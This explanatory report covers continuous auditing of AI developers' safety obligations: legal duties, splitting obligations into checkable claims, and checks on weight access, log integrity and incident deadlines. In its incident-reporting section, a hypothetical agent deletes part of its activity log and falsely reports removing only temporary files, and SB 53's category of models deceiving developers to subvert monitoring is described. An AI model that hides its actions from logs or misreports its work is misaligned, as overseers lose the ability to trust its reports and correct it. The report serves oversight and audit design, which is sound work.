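# Which AI safety obligations machines can verify continuously and which need human judgment

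## What AI safety obligations require and what continuous auditing is

AI safety obligations are what a company that builds or deploys artificial intelligence must do to keep its systems from causing serious harm. They come from laws, commitments the company has signed, and its own safety policy. They range from routine tasks, such as keeping logs, to deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Continuous auditing is a method from accounting, dating from 1989, in which software tests an organisation's records for an auditor as events occur or soon after. It could allow daily checks on AI developers that an inspector might otherwise visit once a year.

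How much continuous auditing can do depends on the obligation. Software is good at verifying that a specified event happened on time and that an authorised person carried it out. It can also measure how a model behaves, but with some error. A model that gave no dangerous answer in 1,000 test questions may still give one to the next user. People have to judge whether a safeguard was adequate to the danger, however much the software logs.

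### The laws and commitments

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. The part that matters most to large developers covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and coding agents. Every provider of such a model must document it, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties.

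Another part of the Act governs "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these requirements were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so anyone listing high-risk duties needs to take the dates from the current consolidated text.

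In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The act closely follows California's law but gives companies less time to report an incident.

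| Source | Status in December 2026 | Duties tied to an event or a clock | Duties tied to a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties in force since 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Mitigate systemic risks; provide "adequate" cybersecurity |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Make a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Determine before release whether the systemic risks are acceptable |
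| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours where it puts life in imminent danger | Review whether mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Report a safety incident within 72 hours | Describe how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk |

Company safety frameworks are older than most of these laws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as serious help with biological weapons, and describe how the company will test for them and which safeguards it should then apply. The frameworks began as promises that a company could rewrite at will, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.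 A developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The newest source is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page text. First, companies should run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent external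 auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. According to the timetable in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same January date, according to the White House wording that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

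All of this is voluntary. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan pointed out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The December statement refers to monitoring models "around critical areas", a phrase that nobody has defined, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Who qualifies as an auditor is also undefined, a gap that Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells such assessments, raised in *Schellman CEO*.

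The Accord's deadlines and its substance require different kinds of proof. A person or a script could confirm that a company signed a contract with an auditor before New Year. But the purpose of the Accord is to have controls that work, and a company could meet every announced deadline before anyone had found out whether its controls work.

### From obligation to evidence

Protecting model weights is one example of an *obligation*. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty also covers the protection of weights. The obligation leaves the method to the company.

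The *control* is the mechanism the company chooses. Suppose only people on an approved list can read the storage that holds the weights, a named security officer must approve each addition to the list, and every permission expires after 90 days unless the officer renews it. An auditor who read only the policy could call this control well designed.

*Evidence* is anything that shows what happened, such as the storage system's access log, the officer's approvals, and the personnel department's list of leavers. Auditors use it to assess *operating effectiveness*, which means whether the control works in practice. For example, an engineer might have left the company on 3 March but had an account that stayed open until June, or somebody might have created an emergency account during an outage and given it permanent access. Software can find both faults, which wouldn't show in the policy document,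 by comparing one list of records with another every night.

The same comparison does not help answer other questions about the weights. If 400 people have properly approved access, the script reports no exceptions (records that depart from its rule), though a security specialist might think 400 is far too many. Whether the arrangement would stop a foreign intelligence service, or a model acting as an agent with an employee's credentials, depends on what the attacker can do and how much risk the company ought to bear, neither of which is in the log.

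### How continuous auditing began

Accountants faced the easier part of this problem first. By the 1980s large companies kept their books in computer systems that processed transactions all day, but auditors still checked them only at intervals, after the fact. In 1989 S. Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed building the auditor's tests into the system. Their embedded audit module was code inside a database application that examined transactions as the application processed them and set aside those that violated a control, for the auditor to review later.

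In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper of AT&T Bell Laboratories described a less invasive design, the Continuous Process Audit System. Putting probes inside a large running system can slow it down, so their system began with copies of key management reports that the company already produced. It sent these over a network to a separate workstation, extracted the figures into a database and analysed them there. Embedded modules could follow later, when the company was replacing its software. Vasarhelyi (1996), in *CPAS/CCM experiences*, recalled that the prototype ran on two very large financial systems.

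In billing, for example, the workstation drew a few direct measurements, called metrics, from each day's reports: the number of bills due to go out, the number the system had held back because of serious data errors, and the dollars billed. It compared each metric with a standard and displayed an alarm when the metric exceeded it. It also tested relations between metrics. Dollars billed should equal the value of invoices received, minus those that failed the system's checks, adjusted for any change in the stock of invoices held over. If invoices worth $10.0 million come in, $0.3 million fail the checks and the held-over stock grows by $0.2 million, the system should bill $9.5 million. If it bills only $9.1 million, $0.4 million is unaccounted for, and the auditor learns this the next day.

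Vasarhelyi proposed four levels of alarm. The lowest reported faults in the auditing system itself. The second alerted the managers running the process to operational problems, the third called in the auditor for a special examination, and the highest warned the auditors and senior management of a serious crisis. Setting the thresholds was harder, and he conceded that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to say how large a variance should trigger an alarm. Badly set thresholds cause exception overload, in which a system flags more exceptions than its reviewers can investigate.

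He also found that tests auditors would normally perform once a year could run daily, and that the examination went deeper. But starting up cost more than a traditional audit, because the knowledge needed to write the rules was spread across many more people than the team had expected. AI companies should expect the same when they first try to write down who may approve what.

The billing system also had an advantage that AI safety mostly lacks. Money that enters the system must either leave it or remain in it, so whether there is a discrepancy doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Records of access and approval come close to this, since every permission in use should match an approval. No such rule connects a model's test results to the claim that it is safe enough to release.

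### Auditing, monitoring and sampling

Continuous auditing has no standard definition. In 1999, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants described it as a way for independent auditors to give written assurance (an evidence-backed conclusion for someone who relies on it) at the time of the events or shortly after. In 2018, Marc Eulerich and Artur Kalinichenko combined earlier definitions and described a nearly real-time electronic system that tests defined objects against predetermined criteria and reports exceptions to the auditor. The 1999 definition centers on a professional's signed opinion, while the 2018 definition describes a tool. This difference matters for AI because a company can install the tool without having anyone independent who vouches for a conclusion.

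Continuous *monitoring* uses the same kind of testing as continuous auditing, but management runs it for its own use. The software may be identical, but the two differ in who writes the rules, who can change them and who receives the exceptions. It is monitoring if the security team that grants access to model weights also runs the nightly comparison and can switch off a rule it dislikes. It becomes auditing when an internal or external auditor controls the rules and receives the results directly. A developer that reports "continuous oversight" of a safeguard could mean either, so an outsider should ask which.

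Both depart from the older practice of periodic sampling, in which an auditor visits once a year or once a quarter and tests some records drawn at random. Sampling is likely to miss rare faults. If a company grants access to sensitive systems 2,000 times in a year and four of the grants lack approval, an auditor who samples 40 grants has about an 8% chance of picking any of the four. If the log is complete and the rule is correct, a script that tests all 2,000 finds all four, each within a day rather than months later. Sampling still has one advantage, because a person who reads 40 files closely may notice something that nobody thought to write a rule for.

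The number of organisations that do this is hard to establish. In a 2006 survey by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, half of the responding American companies reported some form of continuous auditing or monitoring, up from 35% a year earlier. That figure is twenty years old, self-reported, and doesn't separate auditing from monitoring. A company with a single script that looks for duplicate payments would have counted. The survey supports the view that parts of the method have long been ordinary in large firms' internal audit departments, but it is little help in estimating how many run most of their audit that way.

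### Carrying the method over to AI

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) found no established literature connecting continuous auditing with AI, and set out to supply the concept in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that an audit assesses a system at one point in time, so a system that complied on the day of the audit may not comply later. They had in mind systems that keep learning in use. Today's large models change more through new versions, altered safeguards and newly connected tools than through learning in use, but their audits also go out of date.

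They then ran targeted searches for published tools and frameworks for auditing AI. These included IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently, and guidance from the British data protection regulator. They gave each a point for every criterion it met, out of six taken from definitions of continuous auditing, such as whether the tool collected data, ran automatically, repeated its tests regularly and measured results against standards fixed in advance. Few of the frameworks were directly suitable, and many covered only one sector or one problem.

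That survey is a poor guide to the tools of December 2026. Much of what it covered dates from 2018 to 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and fairness toolkits have little bearing on stolen model weights or an agent that breaks into another company's network. A point count also treats all six criteria as equally important, which is implausible. Two of the paper's conceptual points are more useful today.

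Continuous auditing needs a standing connection to the system under test, so Minkkinen and colleagues thought it best suited, for the time being, to a company's internal auditors. This suggests that the new internal teams under the White House Accord could audit continuously from the start, while the external auditors will probably work from snapshots unless the company they audit gives them a permanent feed of its records.

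The other concerns what such a system can audit. The three authors deliberately left the word "principles" out of their definition because, in their view, a principle has to become a norm or standard before software can test anything against it. For example, somebody has to decide on the 90-day limit to turn the principle "protect the weights" into the standard "no account reads the weights without an approval less than 90 days old".

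## Splitting an obligation into claims and deciding which a machine can check

One sentence of a law or a safety policy usually contains several requirements, which seldom need the same kind of proof. Suppose a developer's policy says, "Before we release a new model, the safety committee reviews the test results and approves the release only if the safeguards are adequate." An engineer who tries to automate a check of the whole sentence may give up because no script can judge adequacy. Worse, the engineer may write a script that looks only for the committee's signature and then marks the entire policy as met.

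### Writing the claims

A *claim* is a single statement, taken from an obligation, that someone can find true or false or judge adequate or inadequate. A statement needs further splitting if half of it could be true while the other half is false. The committee might approve a release without reading the results, or read results for a version that engineers changed a week later. So the policy sentence breaks into at least five claims:

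- The committee approved the release before the model became available.
- The committee's members reviewed the test results.
- The tests covered the same version that the company released.
- The model gives dangerous answers less often than the company's limit allows.
- The safeguards are adequate to the danger.

The policy never mentions versions or a limit. Whoever splits the sentence has to add both, because tests of a different version would prove little and no one can judge a test result without a limit to compare it with. These additions are interpretation, and two careful people may split the same sentence differently. It helps to keep the original wording and the name of the person who approved the split beside the claims.

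Each claim needs an actor, an action, a condition, some evidence and an owner. For the approval claim, the actor is the safety committee and the action is approving the release. The condition is that no outside user can reach the model yet. The evidence is the signed approval and the time the deployment system opened access. The owner might be the head of release engineering, who has to answer when the check fails.

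Filling in these fields is tedious, but it exposes problems early. If nobody can name the evidence, software has nothing to check. If the condition says "release" without specifying whether that means a trial with ten partner companies or the public launch, a developer could pass or fail on the same facts depending on which meaning the programmer chose. If a claim has no owner, nobody will close the exceptions it produces.

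### Four questions and three classes

Software can settle a claim only if something records the event. An approval leaves a record, but a conversation in which a manager talks an engineer out of raising a concern usually doesn't, so no rule applied to the company's logs will detect it.

The rule must also be determinate, meaning that two people who apply it to the same record reach the same answer. A company can make "before release" determinate by defining release, but it can't do the same for "adequate". Setting a numerical threshold may only hide the judgment used to choose it.

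Someone must also be able to find out whether a claim is true while the answer is still useful. On the day of release, people can know the model's version but not whether its safeguards will withstand next year's attacks.

Finally, does the auditee (the organisation whose records or controls the auditor is checking) control the evidence? If the release team can edit the approval log, it can enter false approvals that pass a script's check against the rule. The rule is still just as determinate, but the auditor also needs to check a second claim, "the approval log is complete and nobody has altered it", using the same four questions.

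Each claim falls into one of three classes, depending on the answers. The first class, *machine decides*, covers claims for which a record exists, the rule is determinate and the answer comes in time. The approval claim belongs here, as does the claim about versions if the company stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it tested. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does.

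In the second, the *machine measures and a person concludes*. Software can produce a number or a list that bears on the claim, but a person has to judge whether it supports the claim. If 3 of 1,000 test questions drew dangerous answers and the company's limit is 5 in 1,000, software can confirm that the result is within the limit. Someone still has to consider whether the test questions resemble what real users and attackers will ask. The claim that members reviewed the results also takes judgment. A document system can show that a member had a 200-page report open for four minutes, and a person can conclude that the member didn't properly review it.

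In the third, a *person decides*. Software can compile the file on the safeguards and check that whoever made the decision had the authority to make it, but that person must judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

Small changes in wording can move a claim between classes. Adding "on our test set" to the claim about dangerous answers lets a machine check it once someone has graded the answers. The narrower claim is worth checking every day, but it could replace the broader one on the list, leaving nobody responsible for asking how the model behaves outside the test set.

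### What Siemens learned from sorting its audit procedures

Internal auditors at Siemens did this kind of sorting about twenty years ago. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018, a reprint of their 2006 paper) describes a pilot with the company's internal IT audit department in the United States. The research team, which included Miklos Vasarhelyi, who had worked on the earlier AT&T billing system, built software that tested controls in Siemens's enterprise system, where the company recorded its purchases, payments and staff permissions. The audit software ran separately and could only read from the enterprise system, so nobody at Siemens had to prepare an extract for the auditors. This partly solved the problem of who controls the evidence, but Siemens still ran the system that held the original records.

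To save money and time, the team stayed close to the department's existing audit programme. But that programme mixed steps that could become rules with steps that could not, so the team had to redesign some of it to separate them. An AI developer that starts from its existing safety checklist should expect to do the same.

Alles and colleagues concluded that people had "grossly underestimated" how far audit procedures, and even audit judgment, can be turned into formal rules. In *Continuous auditing*, Alles, Tostes and colleagues (2006) called much audit practice "rather idiosyncratic" and observed that hardly anyone had tried to formalise it, which probably explains the underestimate. An auditor may say that spotting excessive access takes experience but, when pressed for an example, may give a good rule, such as that nobody who can add a supplier should also be able to pay one.

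So "this needs judgment" is a weak reason to give a claim to a person until someone has tried to write a rule for checking it. The pilot is much weaker evidence about what fraction of AI safety duties machines could check. It covered IT controls at a company that already had a written audit programme, which is close to the best case, and the people who reported the result had built the system. There is no comparable programme for deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

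The pilot team also identified preventing "alarm floods" as critical, a problem that a sorting exercise can easily miss. They arranged alarms in a hierarchy and sent them to different people according to their roles. Jans and Hosseinpour (2019), in *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst*, count the pilot among the work that confirmed the idea of analysing discrepancies, which is part of having auditors examine only the exceptions. This approach saves labour only if the exceptions are few. Auditors who receive hundreds of trivial alarms a day will probably start to ignore them or ask someone to switch the rule off. Before giving a claim to a machine, it is worth running the draft rule on a few months of old records and counting the exceptions. A rule that flags half of all normal activity usually has a badly written condition.

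### Koch's rubric for stopping an AI agent

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) tries to sort requirements for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as placing orders or sending messages. International standards for managing AI set out what an organisation should pay attention to, but they don't contain rules that software can run, so a company could satisfy such a standard while its agent operated with no effective restraint. Koch wanted to know which requirements should become *runtime guardrails*, mechanisms that intervene while the agent is working, for example by denying an action or holding it for a person's approval.

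The method begins by rewriting each candidate control as a tuple, an ordered list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Koch illustrates it with an agent that buys supplies for a company, under the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.

| Element | Meaning | In the purchasing rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | Who acts: a person, an agent or a sub-agent | The procurement agent |
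| x | The class of action | Creating a purchase order |
| r | The protected resource or outside effect | The vendor record |
| φ | The precondition or relevant context | The vendor is on the approved list |
| δ | The decision: allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite | Allow or deny |
| ε | The evidence to produce | A signed trace of the decision |
| o | The accountable owner | The procurement department |

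This tuple contains the five fields for a claim, plus the resource and the decision. An auditor can use it almost unchanged by replacing "allow or deny" with "pass or exception".

The next step is Koch's rubric of six criteria. The first two columns below give each criterion and the answer that favours a guardrail. The third shows how the criterion applies when an auditor wants to verify the same requirement afterwards.

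| Criterion | Favours blocking at run time | For verification afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Affects only how soon the result must arrive |
| Observability before the action | Software can see the necessary state and context in advance | Evidence that arrives later is also usable |
| Rule determinacy | The policy fits a crisp operational rule | Unchanged |
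| Judgment load | Little social or ethical judgment | Unchanged |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Affects how often to check |
| Evidence clarity | The system can log outcomes and attribute them cleanly | Matters more, because the auditor sees only what somebody kept |

Koch then applied the rubric to five requirements for the purchasing agent. The vendor rule scored high. A rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 (an illustrative figure) also scored high, because the amount is visible before the order goes out and the threshold is exact. A requirement that every action that changes something be attributable and replayable scored medium to high, because logging must happen during the action but replay and review come later.

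The requirement that the agent access only the systems necessary for its work scored high to medium. It contains two claims. Software can verify that the agent stayed within its permissions, but deciding whether the work required all those permissions takes judgment.

Koch gave a low score to the requirement that the ranking of suppliers "remain fair, explainable, and contestable" because it is too open-ended to encode as a fixed check before an action. People disagree about whether fairness to suppliers means choosing the lowest price or, for example, giving new firms a reasonable chance against established ones. Unfairness may also show up only across hundreds of rankings. And a supplier can contest a ranking only after the agent has produced it, so a guardrail that acts beforehand would have nothing to observe. Koch instead proposes designing the ranking carefully, auditing it periodically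 and having people review the exceptions.

But scoring the requirement as a whole misses some useful checks. "Contestable" includes the claim that every rejected supplier received an explanation, and the company could add a rule that someone answers each complaint within 30 days. A machine can check both. Software can also measure how often new suppliers win when their price and quality match those of established ones, which gives a person evidence for judging fairness. Less of the requirement depends on human judgment alone than the low score suggests.

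### Verifying after the fact

Blocking and verifying differ most in how they handle omissions. A guardrail works by intercepting actions, so it is of little use when a company fails to do something, such as send a report to a regulator. Yet a missed report is among the easiest violations to find afterwards, because the deadline has passed and no receipt exists. Anyone who used Koch's rubric unchanged to plan an audit would therefore undervalue many of the duties that software checks best.

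Wrongly flagging an action in an audit also does less harm than wrongly denying it with a guardrail, because the flag takes up some of a reviewer's time while the denial stops legitimate work. Auditing rules can therefore be broader and flag more actions, as long as the reviewers can keep up.

Verification is, however, more exposed to dishonesty than a guardrail is. A guardrail sits in the path of the action, but an auditor depends on records that the auditee may have written. Koch's rubric has no criterion for this. Koch comes closer in a separate list of ways to evaluate the finished controls, which asks whether a third party could later determine which policy the system applied and whether the guardrail really ran. An outside auditor should ask this when deciding which claims a machine can check, before anyone relies on the log.

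Koch presents the method as a proposal and has not tested it on working systems. Nobody knows whether two people scoring the same requirement would agree. The rubric also has no weights, so a requirement with a precise rule but poor evidence could be assigned to either a machine or a human. The rubric is most useful for making planners write down their reasons so that colleagues can dispute them.

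### Audit levels and lists of legal requirements

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, instead distinguish three levels of audit by what the auditor examines. Model-level audits look at what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether filters block harmful answers under attack. System-level audits cover the infrastructure around the model, such as access controls, logging and the protection of weights. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, what the board learns and whether the company follows its own commitments.

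They also estimated how quickly findings at each level go out of date. They rated model-level assurance as decaying fast, because new models appear and attackers find new ways past the safeguards. System-level assurance decays at a medium rate, since logging and access systems change more slowly, and governance-level assurance decays slowly. These ratings are informed judgments without measurements to support them, but the ordering is plausible. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual model-level audit would be out of date within a few months, and two more models would come out before the next audit.

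A claim's level is only a rough guide to which of the three classes it belongs in. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing most suitable for system-level controls and some technical signals close to the model, and annual audits best suited to governance and stable systems. But some governance-level claims can be decided by a machine, such as whether the safety committee's approval came before the release. And a person has to decide whether 400 people is too many to have access to the weights, even though that is a system-level question.

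The levels are more useful for deciding how often to check a claim. Claims about model behaviour go out of date fastest, and most of them are claims that a machine can provide measurements for but can't settle. They therefore need fresh human judgment most often, and this is also the area where specialists are scarcest. If a company automates its access checks and leaves everything else to an annual review, it will have daily assurance about controls that change more slowly, while its assurance about its models will be out of date.

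Gomez and colleagues also warn against relying on governance evidence alone. Before its 2017 breach, Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. The claim "staff install critical patches within the required time" needed to be listed separately, with its own evidence.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) has already done much of the initial splitting. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under eleven requirements, breaks these into 48 sub-requirements, and attaches 66 verification activities drawn from standards, audit manuals and research. It labels each activity as a control (a check on processes or documents) or a test of how the system behaves, and notes whether it concerns the data, the model,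 the company's processes or the final product. There are 53 controls and 13 tests.

Both labels, test and control, cover some checks that a machine can do and some that it can't. Among the tests, software can verify that data is encrypted, but people are needed to verify that a system gives understandable explanations. Among the controls, software can confirm that documents have version histories, but it can't determine whether a system's design respects fundamental rights.

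Many of the activities need another split before anyone can assign them. For example, one activity is verifying that the company has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer. Records can confirm the appointment, but independence depends on who pays the members, who can dismiss them and whether they have ever refused anything. Another is verifying that staff maintain and review tamper-evident logs. Software can confirm that the logs exist and that someone opened them, but opening a log is only weak evidence of reviewing it.

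The mapping is still a good starting inventory, and Buscemi and colleagues offer it as one workable reading of the law that others may revise. They tried it on a system for detecting cyberattacks inside vehicles, which the Swedish truck maker Scania is testing. Low-confidence detections go to a person for verification. A machine can determine whether each one reached someone and how long that person took, but whether the person checked it properly is a separate claim.

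On incident reporting, the mapping is thin. A single activity covers compliant reporting, documentation and learning lessons, with no deadline attached.

### A duty to report serious incidents

The duty in California's SB 53 to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery looks ideal for a machine, because it has a number in it. Split into claims, it looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Owner | Class |
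|---|---|---|---|
| Every event that might qualify is in the incident register | The register, compared with security alerts, customer complaints and staff reports | Internal audit | Machine measures, person concludes |
| Staff correctly decided which events were critical | The file on each event and the written reasons | Incident committee | Person decides |
| The discovery time in the register is right | The earliest alert, message or ticket about the event | Legal department | Machine measures, person concludes |
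| The state received the report within 15 days of that time | The state's receipt | Compliance officer | Machine decides |
| The report describes the incident accurately | The report and the event file | Incident committee | Person decides |

A machine can fully check only the 15-day comparison, and the result is meaningful only if the start time is correct and someone has already decided that the event qualifies.

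It can be hard to decide whether an event counts as a critical incident. Under SB 53, one kind of critical incident involves a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose an agent tidying up a server deletes part of its activity log and then reports that it removed only temporary files. The engineer who finds this might call it a bug. A safety researcher might call it deception, and a lawyer might agree that it was deception but doubt that it shows any greater risk of catastrophe. A language model could draft an argument for each position, but someone at the company has to take responsibility for the decision.

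Software can still check that an authorised person classified each event, gave written reasons and did so within, say, three days of its entry in the register. The time limit matters because a committee that takes three weeks to classify a reportable event will have missed the 15-day deadline. Incidents that put life in imminent danger have a 24-hour limit, so somebody has to judge the danger on the first day.

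Suppose a company automates the check on "we report critical incidents on time" without first splitting it into claims. Its register holds 60 events for the year. Staff classified three as critical and reported all three within 15 days, so the dashboard shows 100%. An outside reviewer reads the files on the other 57 and finds four that should have counted as critical. The company therefore reported three of seven critical incidents on time, or 43%. A comparison with customer complaints reveals an eighth critical incident that nobody had entered in the register, which lowers the figure to 38%.

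The dashboard's arithmetic was right, but it included only incidents that the company had classified as critical. The law covers all critical incidents, however the company classifies them. The error favors the company because every event that staff classify as minor drops out of the calculation, and a company that classifies nothing as critical will never appear late on the dashboard.

The same mistake is harder to notice when it concerns the start of the clock. Suppose an engineer discovers an incident on 1 March, the committee classifies it on 20 March and the company reports it on 30 March. The report came 10 days after classification but 29 days after discovery, and the deadline, counted from discovery, was 16 March. A programmer might innocently count from the classification date because it is the only date recorded in the same field of the same form for every critical incident.

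"Discovery" needs some interpretation. An automatic alert may sit unread over a weekend, and the engineer who opens it on Monday may not understand it until Wednesday. The company can settle most of this in advance with a cautious rule, such as counting the deadline from when any employee first opens the alert. Software can then apply the rule to every event, and lawyers need to review only the cases where the records conflict or no alert exists.

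Software can't fully check whether the register is complete this way. It can list security alerts and complaints that have no matching entry for a person to investigate, but an event that left no trace in those sources will go undetected. Sources outside the company's control, such as complaints that customers sent directly to a regulator, are particularly valuable because nobody at the company can delete them.

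Koch suggests asking whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective or narrows it into a misleading shortcut. This question would have exposed the faulty dashboard. An easy way to apply it is to see how readily one can imagine a company that passes the check and still breaks the law. For "we report critical incidents on time", one misclassified event is enough. Giving the board separate results would fix this: three of three reports on time, four of 57 other events wrongly classified, and one event missing from the register.

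## Building automatic checks on access, logs, release approvals and deadlines

An automatic check on a control usually compares two records, such as a list of permissions and a list of approvals, and reports where they differ. The comparison is easy to program. Most of the work is finding a second record that the people under audit did not write and deciding what the script should report when a record is missing.

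### Access to model weights

To check access to the weights, the nightly script compares permissions with the security officer's current approvals and the list of people who have left. It has to work out what each account can reach, because an engineer who joins a group with access can reach the weights without being named in the storage system's settings.

A nightly snapshot misses access that somebody grants at 10 a.m. and removes at 4 p.m., so the script also needs the log of reads to match each read to an approval that was valid at that moment. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, similarly says that showing what an agent did requires the record of a run, because a configuration can show only what the agent could do.

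Auditors can run these checks without seeing the model's weights. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes probes that use short-lived, read-only credentials to collect settings without accessing source code, prompts or personal data. Commercial compliance tools already collect settings from cloud providers on a schedule. Bandara and colleagues, some of whom work for technology and consulting firms, point out that these tools cover only systems that somebody has declared.

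If a copy of the model weights is missing from the company's inventory, such as a forgotten one on a researcher's test server, it gets no check. The company can look for such copies by comparing its inventory with the cloud provider's bills, which list every storage account it pays for, and by searching for files with the same fingerprint as the weights. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so the search should also list any very large file that nobody can account for. Even if the search finds nothing, someone with proper approval may have copied the weights for an improper purpose.

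### Whether anyone altered the logs

Programmers write most logs for their own use, recording whatever they expect to need when something breaks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) contrasts these logs with an audit record, which has fixed fields and is designed to be complete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists typical fields: which agent acted, who authorised it, what data it reached, what it did, the result of the policy check, and the time. A script can reject any entry that lacks one of these fields.

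The usual protection against later edits is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. An intruder could recompute every later fingerprint, so stronger designs use a secret key or deposit the latest fingerprint with another organisation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification software detected all 500 attempts to tamper with a keyed chain by editing, deleting, reordering or forging entries. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, which a company that writes its own log does have.

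Chaining log entries together doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted the most recent ones. In *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for assistants that watch a user's screen, the chain still verifies after someone cuts off the end of the log or empties it, because any remaining entries still link correctly. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries outside the log would expose the deletion.

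A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They made the harness falsify 28 records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. The hash chain verified all 28 records.

Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of experiments, the records of 19 out of 28 runs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, and they showed no sign that anything was missing.

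Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between it and the model. They compared the two logs to find events that the harness had omitted or invented. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. In another test, a language model that read only the harness's records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the clean ones. These were short coding tasks in a laboratory, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a company should pay for a second log before it pays for better review of the harness's log.

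### Reconciling a log with an independent count

Reconciliation applies the same comparison to a whole service. Suppose all of a service's traffic passes through a gateway, which counts 1,000,000 answered requests in a day, while the service's own log has 999,200 entries. Somebody then has to explain the difference of 800, or 0.08%.

An engineer might find that 610 were automatic health checks, which the logging policy exempts, and that 150 came just before midnight and are in the next day's log. The last 40 are real omissions, from a server whose disk had filled up. The rule can then be changed to exempt health checks, so that nobody has to investigate them again.

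Totals can hide errors that cancel out. If 100 of the log entries match no request at the gateway, perhaps because a server wrote them twice, then only 999,100 answers have an entry and 900 have none. The script should therefore match individual request numbers in both directions. It should also rarely ignore small gaps. A tolerance of 0.1% would let up to 1,000 missing entries a day go unnoticed, and one of them could be the record of a conversation that an investigator needs.

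Zhao gives a short proof that some independent record is necessary. Zhao assumes that a company may leave actions out of its log and that records kept by others are accurate. If the agent could take a forbidden action without changing any of those other records, the company could omit the action from its log, and the auditor would see the same records whether or not it happened. A sound rule has to return the same answer in both cases, and that answer can't be "the company complied". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers only what the log contains.

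Disproving compliance takes much less evidence than proving it, because one authenticated violation is enough, however many other records are missing. Zhao therefore proposes marking each claim as supported, contradicted, or undecidable, and naming the missing record when a claim is undecidable. Many dashboards have only green and red, so a programmer deciding how to display a lost log will be tempted to choose green.

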